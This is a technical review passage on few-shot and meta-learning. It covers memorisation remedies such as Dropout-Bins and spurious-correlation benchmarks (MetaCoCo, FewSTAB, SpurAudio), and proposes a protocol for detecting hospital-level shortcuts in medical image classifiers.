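Jiang and colleagues use the word "confounder" for the cause of memorisation itself. Their causal graph describes successive steps of training, and its main part is

```
labels Y ──> previous start θ′ ──> adapted models Φ ──> predictions ──> new start θ
labels Y ─────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────> new start θ
```

Ideally, the previous starting point would influence the next only through how well the adapted models perform. But the same label space Y shapes both, so θ′ and θ are also correlated for a reason unrelated to adaptation. Jiang and colleagues argue that this correlation makes the learner less likely to adapt to its support sets. In their account, MR-MAML weakens the effect of Y on θ′, while label noise and MetaMix use different versions of the labels at different steps.

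Their own solution is front-door adjustment, a method for estimating a causal effect through an intermediate variable when something else influences both cause and outcome. The adapted models Φ are the intermediate variable. The adjusted update averages over versions θ′ᵢ of the previous starting point:

p(θ | do(θ′), S, Q) = Σᵢ p(θ | Φ, θ′ᵢ, Q) p(θ′ᵢ)

where do(θ′) means setting θ′ by intervention. They approximate this average in two ways:

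- MAML-Dropout switches off random parts of the adapted network when it processes training queries, with different parts for different tasks. The full network is used at test time.
- MAML-Bins adds a second prediction. A clustering algorithm sorts the training images into a few bins, and the network must predict an image's bin as well as its class. For regression, the bins are ranges of the label.

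Later work calls the combination Dropout-Bins. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the earlier remedies on fixed-label tasks, using some results from Yao and colleagues:

| Method | Pose error, 10-shot | Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | Mini-ImageNet, 5-way 1-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 3.10 | 87.4% | 32.9% |
| MR-MAML | 2.91 | 89.3% | 35.0% |
| Random label offsets | 2.55 | – | – |
| MetaMix (with Channel Shuffle for images) | 2.44 | 92.1% | 39.3% |
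| Dropout-Bins | 2.40 | 92.9% | 39.9% |

The confidence intervals of the last two rows overlap in every column. With the deeper Omniglot network, accuracy before adaptation fell from 98.6% to 5.1% and accuracy on new characters rose from 8.8% to 84.4%, which is much stronger evidence that the method works against memorisation.

It is less clear whether the method works for the reason given. The versions of θ′ in the formula should be starting points that training might have produced, but dropout creates copies of a single starting point with parts removed. The method also raised MAML's accuracy on Mini-ImageNet with shuffled labels, from 48.7% to 50.1% with one support example per class. The intervals overlap again, but if the gain is real, some of it probably comes from ordinary regularisation, because shuffling had already removed most of the supposed confounding.

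### Is it the same confounder?

Jiang and colleagues' confounder links one training step to the next, while the hospital's policy links the mark to the disease among the scans in a task. Their graph has no nuisance feature and no task groups. Either problem can occur without the other. Omniglot with fixed labels has Jiang and colleagues' confounder without any obvious nuisance correlation, and the deeper network fails there. Hospital tasks with shuffled labels still link the mark to the disease, even though changing the label mapping should close the path in Jiang and colleagues' graph.

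Jiang and colleagues' remedy, Dropout-Bins, doesn't target the mark either. Dropout is as likely to remove lung signs as the mark. Binning could make things worse if the clustering algorithm groups scans by hospital, because the network would then have to keep the features that identify the hospital. These are only predictions based on how the method works, because none of Jiang and colleagues' experiments deliberately changed a nuisance–label correlation between training and testing. Wang and colleagues, who use Dropout-Bins and MetaMix as baselines, also say that their own paper addresses a different problem from the memory effects Jiang and colleagues study.

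The two problems overlap when labels are fixed and every training hospital uses the portable scanner for its sickest patients. The ideal learner then ignores its support set and fails in a hospital where the pattern is reversed. Shuffling the labels makes a learner use the support set to check which label the scanner's mark goes with, so a remedy for memorisation can greatly improve results on reversed tasks without removing the shortcut. The shortcut still hurts performance on neutral tasks, where the mark doesn't help predict the label.

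### Memorisation, shared shortcuts and negative transfer

Negative transfer is the broadest of the three terms because it describes a result without specifying the cause. Wang and colleagues measured it by adapting MAML to task j with and without first adapting it to task i, then dividing the query loss with task i by the query loss without it. A ratio above 1 means adapting to task i first made performance on task j worse. They found such pairs throughout training on Mini-ImageNet. The ratio alone can't show whether a nuisance was responsible, because the two tasks may instead need incompatible starting points.

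| | Memorisation | Shared shortcut | Negative transfer from other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the learner ignores or overuses | Ignores the support set | Overuses a nuisance feature, with or without the support set | Nothing in particular; one task's training interferes with another's |
| Where it fails | New tasks that can't be solved from the query alone | Tasks where the nuisance correlation changes | Tasks that need a different starting point or different features |
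| What could help | Shuffled or noisy labels, MR-MAML, MetaMix, Dropout-Bins | Training tasks or queries that break the correlation; removing the nuisance from the embedding | Separating or reweighting the tasks that conflict |

A learner can have more than one of these problems. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) describes how a model in ordinary supervised learning can use a spurious feature for most examples and memorise the exceptions, reaching zero training error without using the core feature.

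A few-shot learner could do something similar with whole hospitals. In the ten-hospital example, suppose it identifies the hospital from the query image, as the networks trained on real chest X-rays could, and stores whether the mark goes with sickness or health at each one. It would be right 90% of the time in all ten hospitals without any support set, compared with 74% if it read the mark the same way everywhere. At an eleventh hospital, it would have no stored association to use. Training it to rely on its support set would let it learn the association there, but if sick patients at that hospital usually carry the mark, it would still tend to classify sick patients without the mark as healthy.

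## How image benchmarks build and measure spurious correlations

To test whether a few-shot learner relies on a nuisance feature, researchers need to know which images contain it. Standard image collections label the main object, such as a dog, but not the grass or snow around it. Two benchmarks from 2024 supply the missing information. Zhang and colleagues collected new images for *MetaCoCo* by searching for objects and contexts together. *Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2024) introduces FewSTAB, a method that uses automatic captions to pick suitable images from existing collections.

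### Collecting images by class and context

MetaCoCo has 100 everyday classes and 155 contexts. The contexts are adjectives and nouns that often accompany the class names in WordNet, a database of English words. Zhang and colleagues entered combinations such as "dog on grass" into image search engines and downloaded about a million images. Two annotators checked each image, and the dataset contains the 175,637 that both accepted.

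The researchers then ranked the classes by number of images. The 64 largest became training classes, the next 20 became test classes, and the last 16 became validation classes, which are used to choose between versions of a model. Training classes range from 5,820 images of dogs to 864 of toilets, and test classes range from 857 images of rats to 482 of curtains.

As a side effect of splitting by size, animals and vehicles fill much of the training set, while most of the test classes are household objects and clothing. Contexts also differ between the two sets. Dogs appear with grass, water or snow, among other things, but all 540 images of T-shirts have a colour as their context, and most forks have the context "silver" or "metal". If a learner came to rely on scenery during training, many of the test tasks would be poor at revealing it, because their contexts are the colour or material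 of the object itself.

Test tasks are either same-context or different-context. In a same-context task, the support and query images share their contexts, so if the support set shows dogs on grass, the queries do too. In a different-context task, the queries might show dogs on snow instead.

### What a low CLIP similarity means

Zhang and colleagues also wanted to show that MetaCoCo contains more spurious correlation than earlier benchmarks. They used CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, which turns both into points in the same space. For an image x and its class name t, they computed the cosine similarity

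M(x, t) = f(x) · g(t) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖g(t)‖)

where f is CLIP's image encoder and g its text encoder, and averaged this over all the images. MetaCoCo scored 0.142, and 17 other collections scored between 0.164 and 0.266. Within MetaCoCo, images were slightly more similar to the name of their context than to the name of their class. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the contexts weaken the link between image and class, and that spurious correlations in MetaCoCo are therefore strong.

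I don't think this follows. A correlation depends on how often each class occurs in each context, whereas the measure scores one image at a time. In a collection with 100 images each of dogs on grass, dogs on snow, cats on grass and cats on snow, the background doesn't help predict the animal. If we delete the dogs on snow and the cats on grass, the background predicts the animal perfectly. But if the four kinds of image have the same average similarity to their class names, the average score doesn't change.

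The scores of the other collections are also evidence against this interpretation. Quick Draw consists of line drawings with no scenery, yet it scores 0.168, well below the 0.211 of Mini-ImageNet, whose photographs contain a lot of scenery. EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, scores 0.173. A low score may only mean that the images or class names are unlike those in CLIP's training data, or that the object is small in the frame.

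MetaCoCo's own counts of images by class and context would be a better basis for a measure. In these counts, for example, 55% of fork images and no T-shirt images have the context "silver". Anyone using these counts would still have to decide whether silver color is a nuisance feature of forks or part of what makes them look like forks.

### Low accuracy and the role of context

Few-shot methods do badly on MetaCoCo. Zheng and colleagues trained several of the same methods on Mini-ImageNet, also with a 12-layer residual network and images of 84 by 84 pixels, which allows a rough comparison. These are accuracies on five-way five-shot tasks:

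| Method | How it uses the support set | MetaCoCo | Mini-ImageNet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical networks | Averages each class | 59.5% | 74.5% | 15.0 |
| R2D2 | Fits a ridge regression | 60.1% | 74.4% | 14.2 |
| CAN | Compares images using attention | 62.4% | 76.7% | 14.4 |
| DN4 | Compares small patches of images | 57.7% | 72.9% | 15.2 |
| ANIL | Takes MAML's gradient steps, but only in the last layer | 50.5% | 67.7% | 17.1 |
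| Baseline++ | Trains a new last layer based on cosine similarity | 58.5% | 71.1% | 12.6 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to spurious correlations. But MetaCoCo also has different classes and photographs, and its training and test classes are less alike. Accuracy drops by 13 to 17 points for all six methods, although they use the support set in very different ways. Harder images would explain such similar drops at least as well as contexts would.

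Methods designed for other kinds of shift didn't help consistently. Feature-wise transformation, a technique for domain shift, raised the five-shot accuracy of a graph network from 61.9% to 65.9% but lowered that of another method from 60.6% to 55.8%. Interventional few-shot learning, which is meant to correct for context, made little difference.

Two other results that Zhang and colleagues link to context have simpler explanations. They were surprised that prototypical networks scored 59.5% with a 12-layer network but only 57.8% with an 18-layer one. The 12-layer network, however, has more channels in its later layers and a form of regularisation that the 18-layer one lacks. They also suggest that contexts matter more in difficult tasks, because the method Versa did poorly when the number of classes rose. In ten-way one-shot tasks, Versa scored exactly 10.00% with all three networks, with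 no variation between tasks. A model that gives every query the same label would produce that score, so the training runs had probably failed.

The comparison of same-context and different-context tasks is much better evidence. Both kinds of task use the same test classes from the same collection, so the general difficulty of the images can't easily explain a difference in performance between the two kinds. Zhang and colleagues found that the methods did better when the support and query images shared contexts, and concluded that the learners use context.

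That conclusion is plausible, but accuracy may also fall simply because a query image looks unlike anything in the support set. An example is a dog on snow when the support set shows dogs on grass and cats indoors. Ye and colleagues call this a diversity shift. If the support set instead shows cats on snow, a model that relies on the background is likely to label the dog a cat, so a fall in accuracy is stronger evidence of shortcuts. MetaCoCo's rule for different-context tasks doesn't separate these two cases.

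### How FewSTAB builds a task

FewSTAB deliberately builds the misleading case from the test set of any existing benchmark. A vision-language model, ViT-GPT2, first captions every test image. A language-processing program then extracts the nouns and adjectives, which become the image's attributes. For Mini-ImageNet's 20 test classes, this produced 1,111 distinct attributes in total and about 190 per class. An attribute counts as spurious for a class if it appears in the captions of some, but not all, of the class's images.

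To build a task, FewSTAB picks the classes at random and gives each class c one of its spurious attributes, a_c. Write ψ(x) for the attributes of image x. The rules for choosing images of class c are:

- Support images must have a_c and must not have the attribute chosen for any other class in the task.
- Under the within-class rule, query images must lack a_c.
- Under the between-class rule, query images must lack a_c and must also have the attribute chosen for at least one other class.

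FewSTAB normally applies the between-class rule. If too few images satisfy it, FewSTAB uses the within-class rule, and if that also fails, it starts again with a new task.

A query image may contain other attributes that help to identify its class, such as a table that also appears in the support images. FewSTAB therefore scores each candidate query image by

s(x) = Σ p_a, over the attributes a in ψ(x) that the task has not assigned to a class

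where p_a is the fraction of the candidate images of that class that have attribute a. It keeps the images with the lowest scores.

### A vase-and-bowl task

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the between-class rule with blue vases and green bowls. Take a two-way two-shot task with two query images per class, and suppose the captions describe seven photographs of vases as follows:

| Vase | Attributes | Use in the task |
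|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue, table | Support |
| 2 | blue, flower | Support |
| 3 | blue, green, shelf | None, because it has both colours |
| 4 | white, table | Satisfies only the within-class rule |
| 5 | green, table, flower | Candidate query, score 1 |
| 6 | green, window | Candidate query, score 1/3 |
| 7 | green, table | Candidate query, score 2/3 |

Among the three candidates, two have a table, one has a flower and one has a window, so p is 2/3 for "table" and 1/3 for each of the others. Vases 6 and 7 have the lowest scores, so they become the queries. Repeating these steps with the colours swapped puts green bowls in the support set and blue bowls in the query set.

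A green vase then has the shape of one prototype and the colour of the other, so the nearest-prototype rule misclassifies it if colour has the larger weight, as in the earlier two-feature example. The support set doesn't show whether the two classes differ in shape or in colour, so the outcome depends on which feature the learner already weights more heavily.

### Worst-class accuracy

FewSTAB reports the accuracy on the worst class in each task, averaged over tasks. If M_c(t) is the accuracy on the queries of class c in task t, and there are T tasks,

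worst-class accuracy = (1/T) Σₜ min_c M_c(t)

Suppose a learner gets 50% of vases and 100% of bowls right in one task, and 100% of vases and 50% of bowls right in the next. Its standard accuracy is 75% and its worst-class accuracy is 50%, even though it does equally well on both classes across the two tasks. Worst-class accuracy differs from worst-group accuracy because the worst class can change from task to task and the measure doesn't use task groups.

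Chance alone also lowers worst-class accuracy. FewSTAB's tasks have five classes with 15 queries each. A learner with a 75% chance of classifying any query correctly would have a worst-class accuracy of about 62%, because accuracy varies by chance between classes. A low value is therefore a sign of shortcuts only if it is lower than on ordinary tasks, and Zheng and colleagues report worst-class accuracy on randomly sampled tasks for this comparison.

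### Results for ten methods

Zheng and colleagues tested ten methods on Mini-ImageNet, the larger tieredImageNet, and the bird dataset CUB-200. The ten were the six methods above plus LEO, BOIL, RENet, and RFS. LEO and BOIL are relatives of MAML. RENet compares patterns of similarity within and between images, and RFS trains an ordinary classifier and then fits a logistic regression to each support set. The table gives results for five-way five-shot tasks. The last three columns show worst-class accuracy, with random tasks before the arrow and FewSTAB's tasks after it.

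| Method | Standard accuracy, Mini-ImageNet | Mini-ImageNet | tieredImageNet | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANIL | 67.7% | 25.4 → 14.8 | 30.6 → 13.7 | 45.5 → 31.6 |
| LEO | 67.9% | 41.3 → 26.3 | 57.2 → 29.5 | 59.8 → 46.6 |
| BOIL | 72.8% | 15.2 → 13.1 | 18.6 → 14.9 | 21.3 → 19.2 |
| Prototypical networks | 74.5% | 52.0 → 32.1 | 62.5 → 31.0 | 75.7 → 60.1 |
| DN4 | 72.9% | 42.7 → 27.6 | 40.6 → 16.1 | 73.6 → 59.3 |
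| R2D2 | 74.4% | 50.8 → 35.4 | 61.1 → 31.1 | 75.2 → 58.7 |
| CAN | 76.7% | 54.2 → 36.4 | 64.2 → 31.2 | 61.6 → 41.3 |
| RENet | 80.2% | 56.5 → 36.2 | 63.5 → 30.3 | 71.8 → 52.9 |
| Baseline++ | 71.1% | 44.9 → 29.5 | 59.1 → 30.0 | 29.8 → 16.9 |
| RFS | 78.7% | 55.7 → 36.9 | 62.7 → 31.2 | 74.3 → 55.0 |

Every method did worse on FewSTAB's tasks. The average drop was 15.1 points on Mini-ImageNet, 26.1 on tieredImageNet and 14.7 on CUB-200. Three more recent methods also lost 17 to 18 points on Mini-ImageNet. One of them, BECLR (2024), fell from 55.2% to 37.3%.

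The between-class rule accounts for much of this. With the within-class rule alone, the average drop on Mini-ImageNet was 5.1 points. It rose to 13.3 when the between-class rule was added, and to 15.1 when FewSTAB also chose the queries with the fewest other common attributes. So removing a familiar attribute does some harm, but adding one that belongs to another class does more. MetaCoCo's different-context tasks don't separate these two effects.

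The correlation in the support set causes only part of the drop. When Zheng and colleagues kept the rules for queries but chose the support images at random, worst-class accuracy still fell by 6.7 points on Mini-ImageNet, 15.8 on tieredImageNet and 7.9 on CUB-200, roughly half of the full drop. Shortcuts may explain part of this smaller drop, because random support images sometimes contain the chosen attributes. But the selected queries are probably also unusual examples of their classes, which would make them harder for any learner.

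Standard accuracy and worst-class accuracy are fairly closely related in Zheng and colleagues' figures, although they write that the two do not correlate well on their tasks. For five-shot tasks, the rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, is 0.85 on both Mini-ImageNet and tieredImageNet and 0.83 on CUB-200.

BOIL is the clearest exception, and its figures are suspect. On CUB-200, its standard accuracy is 86.1% and its worst-class accuracy on random tasks is 21.3%. These can't both describe the same set of tasks, because even perfect accuracy on the other four classes would give a standard accuracy of only (21.3 + 4 × 100)/5 = 84.3%. Without BOIL, the correlation on Mini-ImageNet rises to 0.92.

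The methods rank in nearly the same order by worst-class accuracy on random tasks as they do on FewSTAB's tasks, with correlations between 0.90 and 1.00. FewSTAB lowers the scores a lot but rarely changes which method looks best. It does separate some methods, though. On Mini-ImageNet, prototypical networks and R2D2 have almost identical standard accuracy, but R2D2 loses 15.5 points on FewSTAB's tasks and prototypical networks lose 19.9. There is also little sign that recent gains in standard accuracy have made methods less vulnerable to spurious correlations. On tieredImageNet, the five methods with the highest standard accuracy are within a point of each other on FewSTAB's tasks.

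The size of the drop is hard to use as a score on its own. BOIL's accuracy drops only 2.1 points on Mini-ImageNet, but its worst-class accuracy was already so low that it had little room to fall. Comparisons between one-shot and five-shot tasks have the same problem. Zheng and colleagues found larger drops with five shots and describe those tasks as testing for a higher degree of bias. For prototypical networks on Mini-ImageNet, the drop was 7.9 points with one shot and 19.9 with five, but these were similar shares of the accuracy on random tasks, at 36% and 38%.

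**The choice of captioning model.** When Zheng and colleagues replaced ViT-GPT2 with another captioning model, BLIP, the ranking of the methods barely changed, with correlations between 0.98 and 1.00. The two models described the images quite differently, though. On Mini-ImageNet, each found only about a third of the attributes the other found. The stable ranking is limited evidence that the choice of captioning model doesn't matter, because random tasks, which use no captions, produce almost the same ranking.

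The choice of captioning model affects the scores, so scores obtained with different models are not comparable. Prototypical networks scored 60.1% on CUB-200 with ViT-GPT2 and 64.7% with BLIP. Zheng and colleagues suggest that BLIP more often mentioned parts of the bird, such as the beak or wing, in some captions but not in others. FewSTAB then treats those parts as spurious, and a learner that correctly relies on them gets an easier task.

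### Changing only the background

*SpurAudio*, the newest of these benchmarks, takes advantage of the fact that researchers can change the background of a sound recording and leave everything else alone, which is rarely possible with photographs. Abu Ayoub and colleagues mixed each foreground sound with a background 8 decibels quieter, and kept 16,378 clips after checking that people could tell the foreground from the background. They then compared queries that had the same backgrounds as the support set, no background, or changed backgrounds.

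Accuracy was highest when the backgrounds stayed the same, lower when there were none, and lowest when they changed. Familiar backgrounds helped more than having no background noise, even though clips without noise should be easier to recognise, which suggests that the methods used the background as a cue. In a stricter version of the test, every background in one class's support set also appeared in the queries of all the other classes, and every method lost more accuracy than in the standard version. The clips were equally noisy in both versions, so the extra loss probably came from backgrounds that matched the wrong class.

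Large pretrained networks did not remove the problem. With five shots, prototypical networks based on a small four-layer network scored 71.9% with the same backgrounds and 61.2% with changed ones. With CLAP, a large network trained on sounds and text, they scored 95.3% and 87.0%. This loss is smaller in points, but the error rate nearly tripled.

Proto-LP, which classifies all the queries in a task together, helped most, scoring 97.4% and 95.7% with CLAP. Abu Ayoub and colleagues argue that background noise mainly changes the length of an embedding, so methods that ignore length are more robust. This explanation is doubtful for the large networks, because Baseline++ also ignores length and lost 8.7 points with CLAP, slightly more than prototypical networks did. Proto-LP may do better because it uses the other queries, which a system that receives one patient at a time wouldn't have.

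### Correlations in the training tasks

All three benchmarks control the correlation in the test tasks, but none varies a confounder across groups of training tasks. FewSTAB uses learners trained on the ordinary training sets, MetaCoCo has a single training collection, and most of SpurAudio's training tasks have matching backgrounds.

This leaves the cause of the failures open. A learner may misclassify a green vase because its training tasks taught it to give colour too much weight, or because any embedding would do poorly with a support set of only blue vases and green bowls. Some results favour the second explanation. RFS never trains on few-shot tasks, but its average drop on FewSTAB's tasks is similar to that of prototypical networks. CLAP's encoder stayed fixed in the SpurAudio experiments, so the benchmark's training tasks can't have taught it to use the backgrounds.

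To find out what meta-training adds, researchers would have to train the same learner on task groups with different correlations and compare the results on the same test tasks. Few-shot image benchmarks designed this way still seem rare in 2026, if any exist. MetaCoCo's labels would make one possible, since it has hundreds of images each of dogs, bears, buses and trucks with grass and with water. Some training groups could pair animals with grass and vehicles with water, and others could do the reverse.

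## Testing a trained learner for a group-level shortcut

Suppose a learner has finished training on the ten-hospital tasks. We want to know whether it relies on the scanner mark and, if so, whether the training tasks are responsible. I know of no published protocol that answers both questions for a few-shot learner. The procedure below combines steps that researchers have used separately, mostly on ordinary medical classifiers:

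1. Record which group each task came from.
2. List the features that might be nuisances.
3. Measure each one's correlation with the label, separately in each group.
4. Hold out whole groups for testing.
5. From the held-out groups, build matched, neutral and reversed tasks of equal difficulty.
6. Compare accuracy on the three kinds of task at several support-set sizes.
7. Retrain the learner with the correlation removed and repeat the comparison.

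Steps 1 to 4 follow published practice. There are also precedents for neutral test sets and for retraining ordinary classifiers. I added the three-way comparison, how to read it at different support sizes, and the use of retraining on few-shot tasks. As far as I know, nobody has validated the whole procedure on a learner with a known shortcut.

### Finding candidate nuisances

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020) reports that its models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems. Models trained on X-rays from a single region had the same problem. The paper calls for routine reporting of how hospitals collected and processed their images.

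The record should include the machine, department, date and image processing as well as the hospital's name. Zech and colleagues' network could tell two departments apart, but they had to look through the images to learn that one department's scanners stored them with inverted colours.

The list of candidates should also include things that nobody would expect to see in an image. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained models to predict 5 patient traits and 14 details of hospital routine, using about 23,600 hip X-rays. The models predicted all 19 better than chance, with an AUC of 1.00 for which model of scanner was used and 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. Testing whether a feature can be predicted from the image is a useful filter, because a learner can't use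 a feature that leaves no trace there. But a successful prediction doesn't show that a diagnostic model uses the feature.

For step 3, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, use Cramér's V, a measure of association between two categories:

V = √(χ² / (M · min(|Y| − 1, |H| − 1)))

Here M is the number of images, |Y| is the number of classes and |H| is the number of medical centres. χ² measures how far the number of images for each combination of class and centre differs from the number expected if class and centre were unrelated. V ranges from 0 for no association to 1 for the strongest possible association.

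The same formula works for the scanner mark if H stands for "marked" and "unmarked". In a hospital that marks 90% of diseased and 10% of healthy scans, V is 0.8. It is also 0.8 in a hospital with these percentages reversed, because V has no sign. An ordinary correlation coefficient is +0.8 in the first hospital and −0.8 in the second. If we pool all ten hospitals, the coefficient is 0.48, which doesn't match any single hospital. Pooling can also hide an association. Badgeley and colleagues found that 15 of their 19 variables were associated with fracture overall, and the other four were associated with it on at least one scanner.

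Pooling can also distort accuracy. Zech and colleagues' jointly trained network had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined scans from two hospital systems, but 0.805 and 0.733 on the two systems separately. A predictor that ignored the image and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached 0.861 on the pooled scans. A baseline like this, which uses only the nuisance variable, shows how much a shortcut could contribute.

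### Building the three kinds of test task

Badgeley and colleagues' matched controls are the closest precedent for neutral tasks. Their test images included 207 fractures. For each one, they picked the most similar image without a fracture, judging similarity by the listed variables, so that those variables no longer predicted fracture. They also picked images without fractures at random, to check that the smaller test set did not itself change the score. These are the results for a model that saw only the image:

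| How they chose the images without fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
| All test images | 0.78 |
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient traits | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient traits and hospital routine | 0.52 |

The last figure is indistinguishable from chance. Another group's hip-fracture model scored 0.99 both before and after matching, so matching doesn't reduce every detector to chance. However, that model was trained on different data, and its dataset had fewer variables to match on.

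For a few-shot learner, we can build all three kinds of task by resampling the images of a held-out hospital. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 diseased scans, 900 of them marked, and 1,000 healthy scans, 100 of them marked. A two-way task with 5 support and 15 query images per class uses 20 scans of each class. In a reversed task, 18 of the 20 diseased scans are unmarked and 18 of the 20 healthy scans are marked. Without repeating scans, the 100 unmarked diseased scans are enough for only 5 reversed tasks, compared with 10 neutral tasks or 50 matched ones.

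Those 100 scans may also be unusual. If staff use the portable scanner for the sickest patients, the diseased patients without a mark probably have milder disease, with lung signs that are harder to see. We should therefore match severity, class balance and image quality across the three kinds of task. A radiologist could then read the scans with the corners covered to check that the tasks are equally hard.

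In a reversed task, the support and query sets share the reversed correlation, so the support set contains accurate information about the mark. This tests whether the learner can adapt to a hospital with another policy. FewSTAB by Zheng and colleagues and the different-context tasks in MetaCoCo by Zhang and colleagues instead change the attribute or context between the two sets, which tests how the learner performs when the support set is misleading.

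### Reading the results

Suppose the learner was trained with fixed labels, and five-shot tests give these invented results. The second and third rows are two possible results for a control learner that was retrained on tasks in which the mark and the disease are unrelated.

| Learner | Matched | Neutral | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 70% | 52% |
| Control, if the tasks are equally hard | 73% | 72% | 72% |
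| Control, if the reversed tasks are harder | 73% | 72% | 62% |

The original learner's accuracy drops 8 points when the correlation disappears and another 18 when it reverses, which leaves it barely above the 50% expected by chance. The total drop from matched to reversed tasks is therefore 26 points. The first control drops 1 point, so 25 of the 26 can be attributed to the correlation in training. The second control drops 11 points, which reduces the attributable amount to 15.

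Accuracy on the neutral tasks was 70%, higher than the 65% expected if the learner always used the mark in the same way. In that case, accuracy would depend only on how often the mark pointed to the right class, which is 90%, 50% and 10% of the time in the three kinds of task, so neutral accuracy would be halfway between the other two figures. The higher figure could mean that the learner relies less on the mark once the support set shows it to be uninformative, or that the reversed tasks are harder for some other reason. The control helps to tell these explanations apart.

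Splitting the neutral queries in half also helps. One half has the marked diseased and unmarked healthy scans, which fit the majority pattern in training, and the other has the scans that contradict it. If accuracy is 80% on the first half and 60% on the second, different support sets can't explain the gap, because both halves come from the same tasks.

Repeating the test with more support examples shows whether adaptation can overcome the shortcut. The ideal learner described earlier can overcome it only if its training tasks included some reversed hospitals. A gap that closes at 20 examples per class matters little for a hospital that can label 20 scans of each kind, but a lot for one that has only three of each.

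Shuffled labels change how to read the table because a prototype rule that gives the mark too much weight then does equally well on matched and reversed tasks, as in the earlier two-feature example. For such a learner, the neutral and mismatched tasks are the informative ones. A low score only on reversed tasks would suggest that those tasks are harder.

Adding examples to a misleading support set can make its effect worse. In the SpurAudio tests by Abu Ayoub and colleagues, changing the background between the support and query sets lowered a small prototypical network's score by 2.3 points with one support example per class and by 10.8 with five. MAML scored 1.6 points higher with changed backgrounds in one-shot tasks, a difference well within the noise, but 4.2 points lower in five-shot tasks, so a one-shot test alone would have missed the drop.

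### Retraining as a control

Zech and colleagues' experiment with artificial pneumonia rates was an early version of step 7. Carretero and colleagues extended it to a range of correlations, using tissue slides from two centres at a time. They built training sets with the same number of slides but with V at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and always tested on slides with V = 0. They repeated each setting with ten random training samples, using six pretrained models and four datasets.

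Accuracy generally fell as the training correlation rose. The test slides stayed the same, so the decline can't be due to harder test images. A steady decline across five levels is also more convincing than a difference between two training runs, which could be due to chance.

Carretero and colleagues summarise each model by the area under its curve of accuracy against V. This score combines skill with robustness, so a model that stays at 70% gets the same score as one that falls in a straight line from 90% to 50%. A reader looking for shortcuts therefore needs the whole curve.

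For the hospital learner, the control needs tasks in which each class has the same share of marked scans. With the counts given above, a training hospital can supply only 200 scans per class for these tasks, 100 marked and 100 unmarked. The comparison is fair only if the original learner is also retrained on 200 scans per class, with the correlation left in, because otherwise the control may do worse from having less data. Both versions also need the same number of tasks and several random seeds.

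### Supporting checks

**Removing or relabelling the support set.** For a MAML-style learner, we can repeat the earlier memorisation check by comparing accuracy before and after adaptation. A prototypical network can't make predictions without a support set, but we can swap the set's labels. In a two-way task, a learner with 78% accuracy would fall to 22% if it depended entirely on the support set and stay at 78% if it ignored the set. Random shuffling gives a less clear result because some shuffles leave most labels correct. A learner that depends on its support set would average about 50% across shuffles.

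These checks show whether the support set matters, but not which feature the learner takes from it. A learner that reads the mark's direction from the support set and one that compares lung signs would both fall to 22%. Running the check separately on each kind of task tells us a little more. For example, if accuracy on reversed tasks is the same with and without the support set, the learner is probably applying a fixed rule.

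**Swapping the nuisance.** We can add the mark to an unmarked query scan, or remove it from a marked one, without changing the lungs. If the prediction changes, the edit caused it. Making the same edit in the support set tests whether the mark affects adaptation.

*RoentMod* (2026) uses a related method, adding one finding to a chest X-ray that had none and recording how a model's predictions for other findings change. In existing models, adding one finding raised the predicted probability of others. A shortcut may explain the increase, but it could also occur because some chest diseases look alike or because the generated edit changed more than intended.

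An edit can also change too little. Zech and colleagues divided each X-ray into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify the National Institutes of Health as the source with at least 95% confidence. Painting out a mark in the corner would leave most of that information in place, so if the prediction doesn't change, the learner may still be using other traces of the hospital. A swap also can't show that meta-training caused the dependence, because a pretrained network could have had it already.

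**Clustering errors when the groups are unknown.** If nobody recorded where the images came from, we can cluster the misclassified queries by their embeddings and look for something they share. Badgeley and colleagues found that the scanner was the largest source of variation among their images, so the clusters may correspond to groups such as scanners. When the groups are known, we can compare the errors with them directly. De Jong and colleagues did this and traced errors to images of other classes from the same centre.

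Clustering always produces clusters, whether or not they mean anything. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) proposes a stricter test of whether any subgroup has suffered a large loss of performance. Before the test begins, an expert must choose the smallest subgroup and the smallest loss worth reporting. Even a genuine cluster may only contain difficult images, so we would have to test the suspected nuisance on new tasks. If every image fits the correlation, the shortcut causes no errors, so there are none to cluster.

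### Counting groups instead of episodes

Few-shot papers usually draw hundreds of test episodes from the same images and treat them as independent. With 600 episodes and a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% interval is

± 1.96 × 10 / √600 = ± 0.8 points

Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, point out that such an interval describes what would happen if someone repeated the test on the same data. They recalculated it without using any image twice. One collection of textures has 840 test images, enough for only eight five-way tasks, because each task uses 100 images (5 support and 15 query images per class). For one classifier, the interval grew from ±0.5 to ±4.5 points. For a collection of 7.7 million drawings, the usual interval was wider than the recalculated one, because 600 tasks used only a small part of the data.

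Hospitals create the same problem at a higher level, because all the tasks from one hospital share its policies and machines. Suppose the 600 episodes come from eight hospitals whose average accuracies have a standard deviation of 6 points. The interval for a new hospital's expected accuracy is then

± 2.365 × 6 / √8 = ± 5.0 points

where 2.365 is the multiplier from Student's t distribution for eight values. Unlimited episodes from the same eight hospitals would reduce this only to about ±4.9, if the 10-point spread is the spread within a hospital. Getting to ±2 would take about 37 hospitals. The narrower interval of ±0.8 is still valid for those eight hospitals and those images, but a shortcut test is usually about hospitals that nobody has tested yet.

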